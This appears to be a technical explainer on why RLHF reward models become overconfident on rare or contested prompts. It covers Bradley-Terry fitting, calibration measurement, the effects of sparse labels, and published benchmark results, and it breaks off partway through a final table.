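# Reward model overconfidence on rare situations and how to detect and correct it

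## What a reward model's confidence is and when a situation counts as rare

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to answers to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They use the scores to steer a language model towards answers that people prefer. The gap between two scores implies a probability that one answer is better. A reward model is overconfident when that probability is higher than the share of its rankings that turn out right, for example when it gives 95% to preferences that hold 75% of the time.

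Overconfidence is mostly a concern in rare situations, meaning kinds of prompt or answer with few comparisons in the training data. A reward model still returns a score for these, and the score looks no different from one based on thousands of comparisons. There is little direct evidence on whether the implied probabilities are too extreme in these situations.

### Collecting comparisons and fitting scores

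Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. Developers now use RLHF alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. They use RLHF for style and subtle preferences that are hard to put into a rule.

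A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the answer that won the comparison and the answer that lost. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be sure which of two is more accurate. The losing answer can come from the same language model, an earlier version of it or a generator built to produce bad answers. This choice matters because if every losing answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

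The public dataset UltraFeedback covers more than 60,000 prompts, with answers from 17 language models and ratings from GPT-4. HelpSteer2, also public, has 10,681 prompts, with answers rated by more than 1,000 human annotators. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked these and other open datasets against an independent reward model, which gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs in the general-purpose collections. Some of the disagreement is the reward model's own error, but the labels can't be treated as ground truth either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and adds that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

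To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with a single linear layer, so that the network takes in a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference of their scores:

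p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ, the sigmoid or logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training minimises the average of −log p over the dataset, with the chosen answer in the place of A, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. A few margins show what the formula does:

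| Margin | Probability for the higher-scored answer | Odds | Loss if annotators chose that answer | Loss if they chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

With plentiful comparisons and a flexible enough network, the Bradley-Terry loss tends to produce probabilities that match annotators' preferences, so it does not inherently favour overconfidence. For example, if 70 out of 100 annotators prefer A on some prompt and all 100 judgments are in the training data, the average loss is lowest at a probability of exactly 70%, or a margin of about 0.85. In rare situations, the training data has too few comparisons to meet the first condition.

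### What a score means and how training uses it

Take any reward model and add 5 to every score it gives for one prompt. Nothing observable changes. Both answers in each pair go up by the same amount, the 5 cancels in the subtraction, and the probability stays where it was. The same holds for any constant c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

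The training data therefore cannot fix the zero point for any prompt, and comparing scores across prompts is a mistake. The implied confidence that one answer is better than another depends only on the difference between their scores for the same prompt. If two answers to a cooking question score 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question score 7 and 6, the implied confidence is 73% in both cases, and the 7 is no evidence that the legal answer is better than the cooking answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that an application that needs calibrated confidence needs a further step to produce it.

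Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but it turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 2, which raises the model's confidence from 73% to 88%. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so two reward models can have identical accuracy while one is far more confident than the other.

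How much this matters depends on how developers use the scores. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change which answer is kept.

The other main use is reinforcement learning, with algorithms such as PPO and GRPO. The language model (the policy, in this setting) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds the policy near a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. Zhao gives the standard derivation of the policy that maximises score minus penalty. For each prompt it is

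π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model. A constant added to all scores for the prompt drops out once more, when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The margin does not drop out. The odds between two answers are the reference model's odds times exp(margin / β), so with β = 1 a margin of 3 multiplies the odds by 20, and a margin inflated to 6 multiplies them by about 400. Real training only approximates this optimum, and GRPO standardises the scores within each group of answers, which removes any common scale factor. Still, the formula shows why the size of a margin can matter in reinforcement learning when it makes no difference to best-of-N.

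### Calibration, and a trap in measuring it

A reward model's confidence on a pair of answers is the probability it gives to the answer it scores higher, so it is at least one half. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the rankings with 80% confidence agree with the annotators' labels. Those labels are the only standard of correctness in comparison data.

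The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the comparisons into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 comparisons:

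| Average confidence in bin | Comparisons | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 500 | 54% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 75% | 300 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | | | **0.050** |

The model gets one preference in five wrong in the bin where its confidence is 95%, even though the ECE is only 0.05. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, because it uses absolute differences. The individual bins show that the model is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in all of them.

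Average calibration can also hide errors within groups. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. If it rains on 20% of one group of days and 40% of another group of the same size, a forecast of 30% for both looks perfect in the pooled data but is wrong for each group. The same can happen with rare prompts. Suppose a reward model makes 1,000 comparisons at 80% confidence, 900 on common prompts and 100 on rare ones. If it is right on 82% of the common ones and 62% of the rare ones, it is right on 800 overall. Its confidence matches its pooled accuracy, but it is overconfident by 18 points on the rare prompts as a group.

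Thies and colleagues also proved that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on picking the best of several answers, or vice versa. A reward model with a low pairwise ECE can therefore still give miscalibrated probabilities for a best-of-four choice.

ECE has a further problem that is specific to preference data. Datasets store the chosen answer of each pair in a fixed position, usually first. If someone computes ECE straight from such a file, using the probability of the first answer as the prediction, the correct label is 1 in every row. Consider a reward model that gives 70% to the answer it prefers in each of 100 pairs and is right in 70 of them, so that it is perfectly calibrated. In the file, 70 rows have a probability of 0.7 and 30 have a probability of 0.3, all with the label 1. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.7, so the ECE comes out as 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 when it should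 be 0. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes this problem and notes that only a perfect predictor with probabilities at the extremes could get an ECE of zero this way.

There are two ways out, and they give the same overall ECE:

- Use the confidence of the predicted winner, whichever answer that is. All 100 pairs then sit at 0.7, with 70 right.
- Enter every pair twice, once in each order, with labels 1 and 0. There are then 100 rows at 0.7, of which 70 have the label 1, and 100 rows at 0.3, of which 30 do.

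*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses both orders of each pair, so its plot of observed frequency against predicted probability is symmetric about the centre. Overconfidence makes the curve too flat, above the diagonal on the left half and below it on the right. Fixed ordering is still common in code. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always puts the preferred item second, so every label is 1 and its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

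Even a correct ECE needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a reward model that gave 50% to every answer would have an ECE of zero and be useless. Shen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they flipped 30% of the training labels in UltraFeedback. The model's probabilities clustered around one half, and its calibration error fell.

The literature uses "overconfidence" both for a reward model that puts too high a probability on its own rankings and for one that gives higher scores to confidently worded answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the second kind by attaching a high or a low confidence statement to identical answers. The reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence version higher 89 times.

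### Rare prompts, rare answers and contested prompts

People who worry about reward models "in the tail" can mean different situations, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

**Rare prompts** are requests of a kind that seldom occurs in the comparison data. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts of four open datasets into twelve task categories. Requests for information made up 37 to 51% of each dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up 2 to 6% each. They studied the datasets as material for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparison pairs without a separate reward model, but reward models are fitted to pairs of the same form. A percentage is only a rough guide to rarity because the datasets differ in size. Two per cent would be about 5,500 pairs in TuluDPO, the largest of the four, and about 200 in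 HelpSteer2. Such broad categories also include much rarer kinds of request. For example, a dataset may cover planning a week of meals well but have little on planning a funeral in an unfamiliar religious tradition.

**Rare answers to ordinary prompts** are harder to spot because checking the prompt does not reveal them. The training data may hold thousands of comparisons of answers to everyday science questions but none in which an answer is ten times the usual length or cites invented studies. Zhao uses a medical example in which annotators prefer a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That label does not show how much of the preference was for caution, how much the annotators cared about brevity, or how they would have compared two longer answers. The reward model has to extrapolate, and many different extrapolations fit the same labels. What counts as a rare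 answer also changes during reinforcement learning, because the updated policy can produce styles, lengths and formats that the annotators never saw.

**Contested prompts** are those on which informed annotators prefer different answers because their values or tastes differ. They need not be rare. Questions about politics or religion are common, and so is the choice between a concise answer and a complete one. On these prompts, there is no single correct ranking for the reward model to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling comparisons from many evaluators produces a single score that reflects who the evaluators were and how the training procedure combined their judgments, rather than a neutral human preference. If 60% of a developer's annotators favour one answer, 60% is the calibrated confidence for that group, but the calibrated figure could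 be 40% for another group.

A prompt can be both rare and contested. A question about end-of-life care in a small religious community may be both, and it is very hard to fit a reliable score to labels that are few and divided. But a prompt can easily be one without the other, and the appropriate confidence differs in each case. If a rare prompt has a plainly better answer, nearly all annotators would agree on it if asked, so moderate confidence reflects only the lack of data. Moderate confidence on a contested prompt is correct, and would remain so even with a million comparisons.

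### Ignorance and disagreement

Statisticians draw the matching line between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more comparisons would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains however much data one collects, which for preferences is mostly real disagreement between people, plus the slips and inconsistencies of individual annotators. (Two early figures that Shen and colleagues cite put human agreement at 73% and 76%.)

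*RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition. Let Y be 1 if an annotator prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the parameters of the reward model, about which the training data leave some doubt. For a given pair,

total variance of Y = variance over θ of the predicted probability + average over θ of p(1 − p)

The first term after the equals sign is epistemic and the last is aleatoric. For example, we could train ten reward models on the same data from different random starting points. If all ten give a probability of 0.5 on one pair, the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.25, and every model predicts that annotators are evenly split. If five models give 0.9 and five give 0.1 on another pair, the average is again 0.5 and the total variance is again 0.25, but 0.16 of that variance is epistemic. Each model predicts that annotators mostly agree, but the data don't determine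 which response they prefer.

An ordinary reward model cannot show this difference, because it returns one score per answer and therefore one probability per pair. Any one of those ten models would report 90% confidence on the second pair, even though others would be just as confident in the opposite ranking. The usual Bradley-Terry setup also treats every disagreement as random noise around a single fixed reward function, whether two annotators differ over euthanasia or one of them misread the question. Other researchers let the reward vary randomly, which makes the preference probabilities less extreme where that variation is large.

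How a developer should respond to an overconfident score depends on whether the prompt is rare or contested. Collecting more comparisons is sensible for a rare prompt, because more data can remove the uncertainty. If the prompt is contested, more comparisons will measure the split more precisely, but someone still has to decide what the language model should do about it.

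## Why few comparisons produce extreme scores

Widening the margin in favour of the answer an annotator chose always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss on that comparison. On a common kind of prompt, some annotators will have chosen the other answer, and a very wide margin raises the loss on their comparisons. A rare kind of prompt may have no such disagreement in its labels. In that case no finite margin minimises the loss, and the fitted confidence keeps rising for as long as training runs.

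### One comparison and an infinite margin

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options, such as three answers to the same prompt, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer option 1 to either of the others with probability σ(1), or 73%. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

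Option 1 will win about 731 of the thousand comparisons, so the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1, which is correct. A wider margin would lower the loss slightly on each of the 731 wins but raise it by much more on each of the 269 defeats.

Option 3 appears in only one comparison, so its score affects only one term of the loss. If option 1 won that comparison, the term is −log σ(r₁ − r₃), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10. This keeps falling as the margin grows, and lowering r₃ doesn't change any other term, so the best fit is r₃ = −∞. If option 3 won, which happens with probability 27%, the best fit is r₃ = +∞ for the same reason.

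The model is overconfident either way, because it is certain about a pair on which annotators split 73 to 27. In 27% of cases it also ranks the pair backwards, and anyone who used the scores to pick an answer would pick option 3. Comparing options 1 and 2 another million times wouldn't change that. The problem gets worse as the number of rare options grows. With ten of them, each as bad as option 3 and each compared once with option 1, the chance that at least one gets an infinitely high score is 96%.

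Zhu and colleagues turned the example into a theorem. For any dataset size n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores' expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In their problem, each comparison pairs options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n and options 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance that exactly one comparison involves option 3 is at least 0.36, and the chance that option 3 wins it is above 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09. This bound is conservative because the expected loss is also infinite when option 3 loses its only comparison. The model then predicts with certainty that option 3 will lose, but 27% of new annotators would prefer it.

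The theorem assumes that each option has its own unbounded score, fitted independently of the others, and that training reaches the minimum of the loss. It also assumes that the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so that it appears about once regardless of the dataset's size. If the frequencies stay fixed, the fitted scores converge to the true rewards, because even a rare pair eventually gets thousands of comparisons. A shrinking frequency arguably describes preference data better, because a larger collection of prompts also covers more topics, and some kinds of request will still occur about once in it.

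Statisticians have long known this problem from sport. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. Standard software gave the 76ers a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs and printed no warning. Taken literally, that score gives them about a one in 230 million chance of beating the Spurs. The best-fitting score was minus infinity, and the software reported the value its algorithm had reached when it stopped.

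### How often a few labels agree by luck

The 76ers had played 17 games, so a score can run off to infinity on more than one comparison. It only takes unanimity, and small samples are often unanimous by chance. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A on some kind of prompt and that the training data hold m independent labels for it. All m agree with probability

0.7^m + 0.3^m

where the first term covers unanimous votes for A and the second covers unanimous votes for B. Now give the reward model one free margin for this kind of prompt and train it to the minimum of the loss. It will match the frequencies in the labels, so a 2–1 split produces a confidence of 67% and a 3–0 split produces 100%. Averaging over all possible splits gives the following:

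| Labels (m) | Chance that all agree | Average confidence | Chance that a new annotator agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 2 | 58% | 79% | 58% |
| 3 | 37% | 79% | 61% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% | 63% |
| 10 | 3% | 71% | 66% |

With three labels, the model is 79% confident on average but right only 61% of the time. With ten labels, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks to about 5 points. Accuracy (last column) can't exceed 70%, because 30% of people prefer B, and it falls below 70% when the labels happen to favour B. When the preference is stronger, larger sets of labels are more likely to be unanimous. If 90% of people prefer A, ten labels all agree 35% of the time, although being certain is then a smaller error.

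*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a handful of labels. The format of the data also contributes, because a record that A won sets a target probability of 1 even if the annotator found the two answers almost equally good. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a model can reach that target only with an infinite margin between their scores.

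At the level of individual answers, most preference datasets fall in the top row of the table. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a typical dataset compares each answer only once, with one other answer, so N answers have only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 20,000 answers, that is about 200,000 comparisons, but the dataset would have only 10,000. The paper contrasts this with public leaderboards that rank language models by Bradley-Terry scores. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000, and it did not need to predict scores for untested models.

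### Overconfidence with plenty of data

A reward model copes with such sparse data because it computes scores from features, meaning numbers that describe a prompt and an answer. In a real reward model these are the values in the language model's last hidden layer. Write φ(x, y) for the list of features and w for the list of weights on them, so that r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). The margin is then

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B))

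and its sigmoid is the probability that A wins. This is exactly a logistic regression whose inputs are differences between feature lists, as Zhao also observes, so results about logistic regression carry over to Bradley-Terry training when the features are fixed. The two quantities that matter are d, the number of weights, and n, the number of comparisons.

In this setting, scores grow without limit if some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly, because scaling up those weights always lowers the loss. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) recounts a classical result by Thomas Cover about labels assigned by coin flip. In large problems, some set of weights almost surely fits all of these labels perfectly if the number of features is more than half the number of comparisons. A model with 600 features trained on 1,000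 comparisons would thus assign probabilities approaching 1 to random labels. Candès and Sur proved that the threshold is lower than one half when the labels depend on the features, and that it keeps falling as the dependence gets stronger.

Below the threshold, the scores are finite but still too extreme. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression under seemingly ideal conditions, with labels that truly follow the logistic model and far more observations (n) than weights (d). They proved that the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level above one half, by approximately a constant times d/n. The constant depends on the confidence level and on how strong the true preferences are.

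Their proof shows where the error comes from. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones and θ the angle between them. Among pairs with a fitted margin of t, the true probability is the average of

σ( (‖w*‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖) × t + ‖w*‖ sin θ × Z )

over a standard normal variable Z, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the fitted weights are too long, the factor in front of t is below 1 and the true margin is usually smaller than the fitted one. The term with Z is the part of people's preferences that the fitted weights miss because they point in a slightly wrong direction. It averages to zero as a margin, but the sigmoid flattens out at high values, so upward errors add less probability than downward errors remove.

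Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features and found that the fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average. With that error, a true margin of 2 (a probability of 88%) would typically become a fitted margin of 3 (95%). Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, extended the theory to correlated features.

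Bai and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, training without regularisation, and that d and n grow together. If d stays fixed while n grows, the remaining error is about as likely to be underconfidence as overconfidence. Their experiments suggest that the overconfidence finding is fairly robust. In simulations with 100 features, the model was overconfident at every sample size from 400 to 10,000, and more so at the smaller ones. It was also overconfident on 25,000 real photographs with 3,072 features each, where the inputs were not Gaussian and the labels did not come from a logistic model. The finding does depend on the shape of the sigmoid. They built an alternative curve that produces slight underconfidence, though in their simulation this appeared only at confidences between 50% and 51%.

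The ratio d/n may also apply to each slice of the data separately, but this is an inference that Bai and colleagues did not prove. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 weights and 100,000 comparisons, for a ratio of 0.01, and 20 of the weights matter only for legal questions in a minority language, which have 100 comparisons. The ratio for that slice is 0.2, the same as in the simulation by Sur and Candès. The theorem of Bai and colleagues concerns the average over a single Gaussian distribution in which every feature varies in every observation, so no feature is rare. If the slice shared no weights with the rest of the data, the loss would split into two separate regressions and the theorem would apply to each, provided both were large. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that rare preferences depend on dedicated circuits that get little training. A slice that shares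 most of its weights with common prompts could behave very differently.

*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, rescaling a model's margins can restore calibration in this kind of regression. But the right amount of rescaling depends on d/n, so if the earlier inference is right, a constant that suits the whole dataset would leave a slice with a higher ratio overconfident.

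### What keeps real scores finite

In practice, reward models give moderate scores even though most of their training pairs have only one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe these models as underfit because training stops well short of the optimal rewards, which are infinite for such labels. They consider this underfitting an advantage of RLHF over methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons.

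Shared parameters are probably the main reason. If options 2 and 3 in the earlier example have identical features, the model has to give them the same score. Option 3's single win over option 1, which previously sent its score to plus infinity, is then pooled with the thousand other comparisons. Option 1 has now won 731 of 1,001, so the fitted margin moves only from 1.000 to 0.996, and the model correctly gives option 1 a 73% chance of beating option 3. Sun and colleagues compare this to sports analysts predicting a new team's results from its players and funding before it has played a match. They also proved that the error of a neural network trained with a Bradley-Terry loss shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the features.

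The features come from the language model's pretraining on a huge amount of text, so an insult probably has much the same internal features in a reply about beekeeping as in one about cooking. The comparisons then only have to teach the model that insults are bad. The effective d may therefore be far smaller than the number of parameters, which runs into the billions. It is hard to estimate how much smaller, so it is also hard to turn the d/n result into a number for any particular reward model.

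Short training also helps keep scores from becoming extreme. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent pushes the weights to infinity, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. With a single comparison and a small step size, for example, going from a margin of 3 to 6 takes about 18 times as many steps as going from 0 to 3. Developers usually stop long before that. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on a public dataset, using labels from a larger reward model, and the loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two epochs (passes through the data).

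They also calculated the effect of a single gradient step in the three-option setting when all scores start equal. Each option's score changes in proportion to its wins minus its defeats. Suppose again that option 3 won its only comparison, which was against option 1. Option 1 then has 731 wins and 270 defeats, for a balance of +461, while option 2 has −462 and option 3 has +1. Option 1 therefore leads option 2 by 923 units and option 3 by 460. If the step size makes the lead over option 2 equal to its true value of 1, the model gives option 1 a 62% chance of beating option 3, even though it lost their only comparison. This is an idealisation, since one epoch usually consists of many steps, but it shows how stopping early prevents a single comparison from producing an extreme score.

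Stopping training early can also make the reward model underconfident. If common prompts barely involve the features of some rare kind of answer, a short training run will leave the score margins for those answers near their starting values, even where annotators would mostly have agreed.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights or extreme predictions, rules out infinite scores. The penalty that Kosmidis and Firth analysed always gives finite estimates and pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. With one free margin, it works like adding half a win to each side. One label then gives 75% confidence and three unanimous labels give 87.5%, whereas the unpenalised fit gives 100% in both cases. The penalty can't correct a misleading label, though. If option 3 won its only comparison, the penalised model would still favour it with 75% confidence. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for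 Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), a penalty on divergence from a prior distribution similarly keeps a reward model's margins finite. Bai and colleagues warn that the penalty strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration.

### When a rare case inherits the common verdict

Sharing a score worked well in the last example because options 2 and 3 were equally good. Suppose instead that option 3 is better than option 1 by a margin of 1, and that the reward model still can't distinguish it from option 2. The model will continue to give option 1 a 73% chance of beating option 3 when the true chance is 27%. A few labels on option 3 will hardly affect this. The shared margin would reach zero only after about 1,000 such labels, as many as there are for option 2.

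Any feature that predicts the winner on common prompts but misleads on rare ones can cause a similar problem. If longer answers usually win because they are more complete, a reward model may learn to favour length instead of completeness. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot rule out such alternatives. A model that has learned to favour length will be confidently wrong on a rare kind of request where the best answer is one sentence long, because thousands of common comparisons reinforced that preference.

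There is good evidence that reward models pick up such shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested their reliance on several surface features and found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. It traced the biases to patterns in the training data. The tests did not single out rare prompts, so they don't show how much worse the problem gets there. Trying to remove a shortcut can also do harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two corrections for length bias weakened the link between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer answer.

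Zhu and colleagues attribute overconfidence to variance, which comes from chance in which labels end up in the dataset, but they concede that bias may contribute. Bias arises when a reward model carries over a mistaken score from common prompts to rare ones, and it is harder to notice than variance. If a score is extreme because of one lucky label, a reward model trained on a fresh sample of comparisons will often give a different score. An error carried over from common prompts would probably recur, because the same prompts would dominate the new sample.

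## What has been measured on unfamiliar prompts and answers

We can't tell from theory alone whether real reward models are overconfident on unfamiliar material, because scarce labels push margins up while shared features and short training hold them down. Finding out requires comparing confidence with accuracy on such material, which few people have done. In 2024, Shen and colleagues looked for earlier measurements of reward model calibration and found one paper. Researchers have published more since then, but most of it either gives a single calibration figure for a whole benchmark or measures only accuracy.

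### Translated and scrambled summaries

That one paper came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The test data were comparisons between two summaries of the same text, and the model's training data included English comparisons of this kind. To create unfamiliar material, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They computed the ECE with ten bins. The results for translated text are averages over the three languages:

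| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

The sum in the last column is an upper limit on the model's average confidence, and equals it if the model was overconfident in every bin. In that case, translating the answers lowered accuracy by almost 7 points but confidence by only about 1, while translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and confidence by nearly 6. Calibration therefore improved when the prompts were translated, but LeVine and colleagues consider the improvement slight and conclude that unfamiliar prompts leave calibration largely unaffected. This counts against the hypothesis that reward models become overconfident whenever a prompt is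 unlike their training data. Even on familiar prompts with familiar answers, the ECE was above 14%, as the first row shows.

Translation gives only one degree of unfamiliarity, so a second test varied it by inserting, deleting or replacing words with a set probability, using random words from the same language. This was repeated ten times at each setting. With light scrambling of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the model became more overconfident. With heavier scrambling, confidence fell quickly to match accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. Results on the translated summaries resembled those on summaries with about 15% of their words scrambled.

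The good calibration on the most heavily scrambled text may not be very informative. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambled words resemble any real change in the data, and they note that the original label may no longer hold for a badly scrambled summary. Confidence should be near 50% when comparing two strings of random words, and a model will produce that if it gives both a similarly low score. A rare prompt with two fluent answers is much closer to the lightly scrambled case, where the model did worst.

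Scrambling the prompts hardly affected calibration, but this offers limited reassurance because the model apparently based much of its ranking on the summaries alone. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy and confidence by less than the authors expected, and a model that makes little use of the prompt can't become overconfident because of it. Translation leaves the task unchanged, since the better summary of an English post is still the better summary when the post is in French. A rare request may change what makes an answer good, and neither test covers that case.

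### Calibration on whole benchmarks

Thies and colleagues covered many more models. They took the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which most prompts come with four answers, only one of them correct. They turned the four scores into probabilities that each answer is the best one. (The formula in the paper divides each raw score by the sum of the four, which fails for negative scores, so they presumably exponentiated the scores first.)

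Their ECE pools all four probabilities for each prompt, which makes it smaller than an ECE for the top answer alone. Suppose a model gives 95% to its top answer, splits the remaining 5% evenly among the other three, and is right 75% of the time. The top probability is 20 points too high and each of the others is about 7 points too low, so the pooled ECE is 10 points, compared with 20 for the top answer alone.

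The more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This may be partly because, when two overconfident models have similar confidence, the more accurate one has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration was most strongly linked to accuracy on safety and on "Focus", a category that tests whether a model can spot off-topic answers. The link was weakest for accuracy on maths and on instructions with checkable constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can ruin an answer in these two categories, which makes confidence less informative. But these are correlations across models, so they don't show that any given model is worse calibrated on maths than on safety. The categories also don't measure how often similar prompts occurred in training.

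*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also found that accuracy and calibration improve together. Its reward models output probabilities for grades of quality and were tested on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The baseline, a general language model with 32 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 26.7%. The trained reward model had an accuracy of 81.0% and an ECE of 10.6%, and a version with an additional tuning method had 90.9% and 5.2%. This ECE measures calibration on whether an answer is bad, normal or good, so it isn't directly comparable with an ECE for pairs of answers.

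The lowest figure comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*. They trained reward models on 186,000 answers from real conversations, which they graded by how the user reacted in the next message. They report an ECE of 2.76% on the "Normal" part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. To get it, they first fitted two constants, a and b, that turn a margin into a confidence:

confidence = σ(a × margin + b)

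They fitted the constants on half of the test data and measured the ECE on the other half. They report an ECE of 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model, but don't say whether they rescaled its margins too.

The 2.76% therefore shows that the margins can be rescaled into accurate probabilities once someone has labelled a sample of similar prompts. Rare prompts usually have no such sample, and a rescaling that fits the benchmark as a whole may not fit them. Larger margins did go with higher accuracy. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a margin above 0.2, about half of the total, accuracy was 87%, compared with 77 to 78% on all pairs.

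Another result in the paper is about accuracy, but it shows how much can depend on very few labels. Users often complain when a language model refuses a dangerous request, and a naive pipeline would record the refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues found and fixed about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of the dataset. They then trained their smaller model again without this step:

| Test prompts | Accuracy with the fix | Accuracy without it |
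|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, where the refusal should win | 90.4% | 28.5% |
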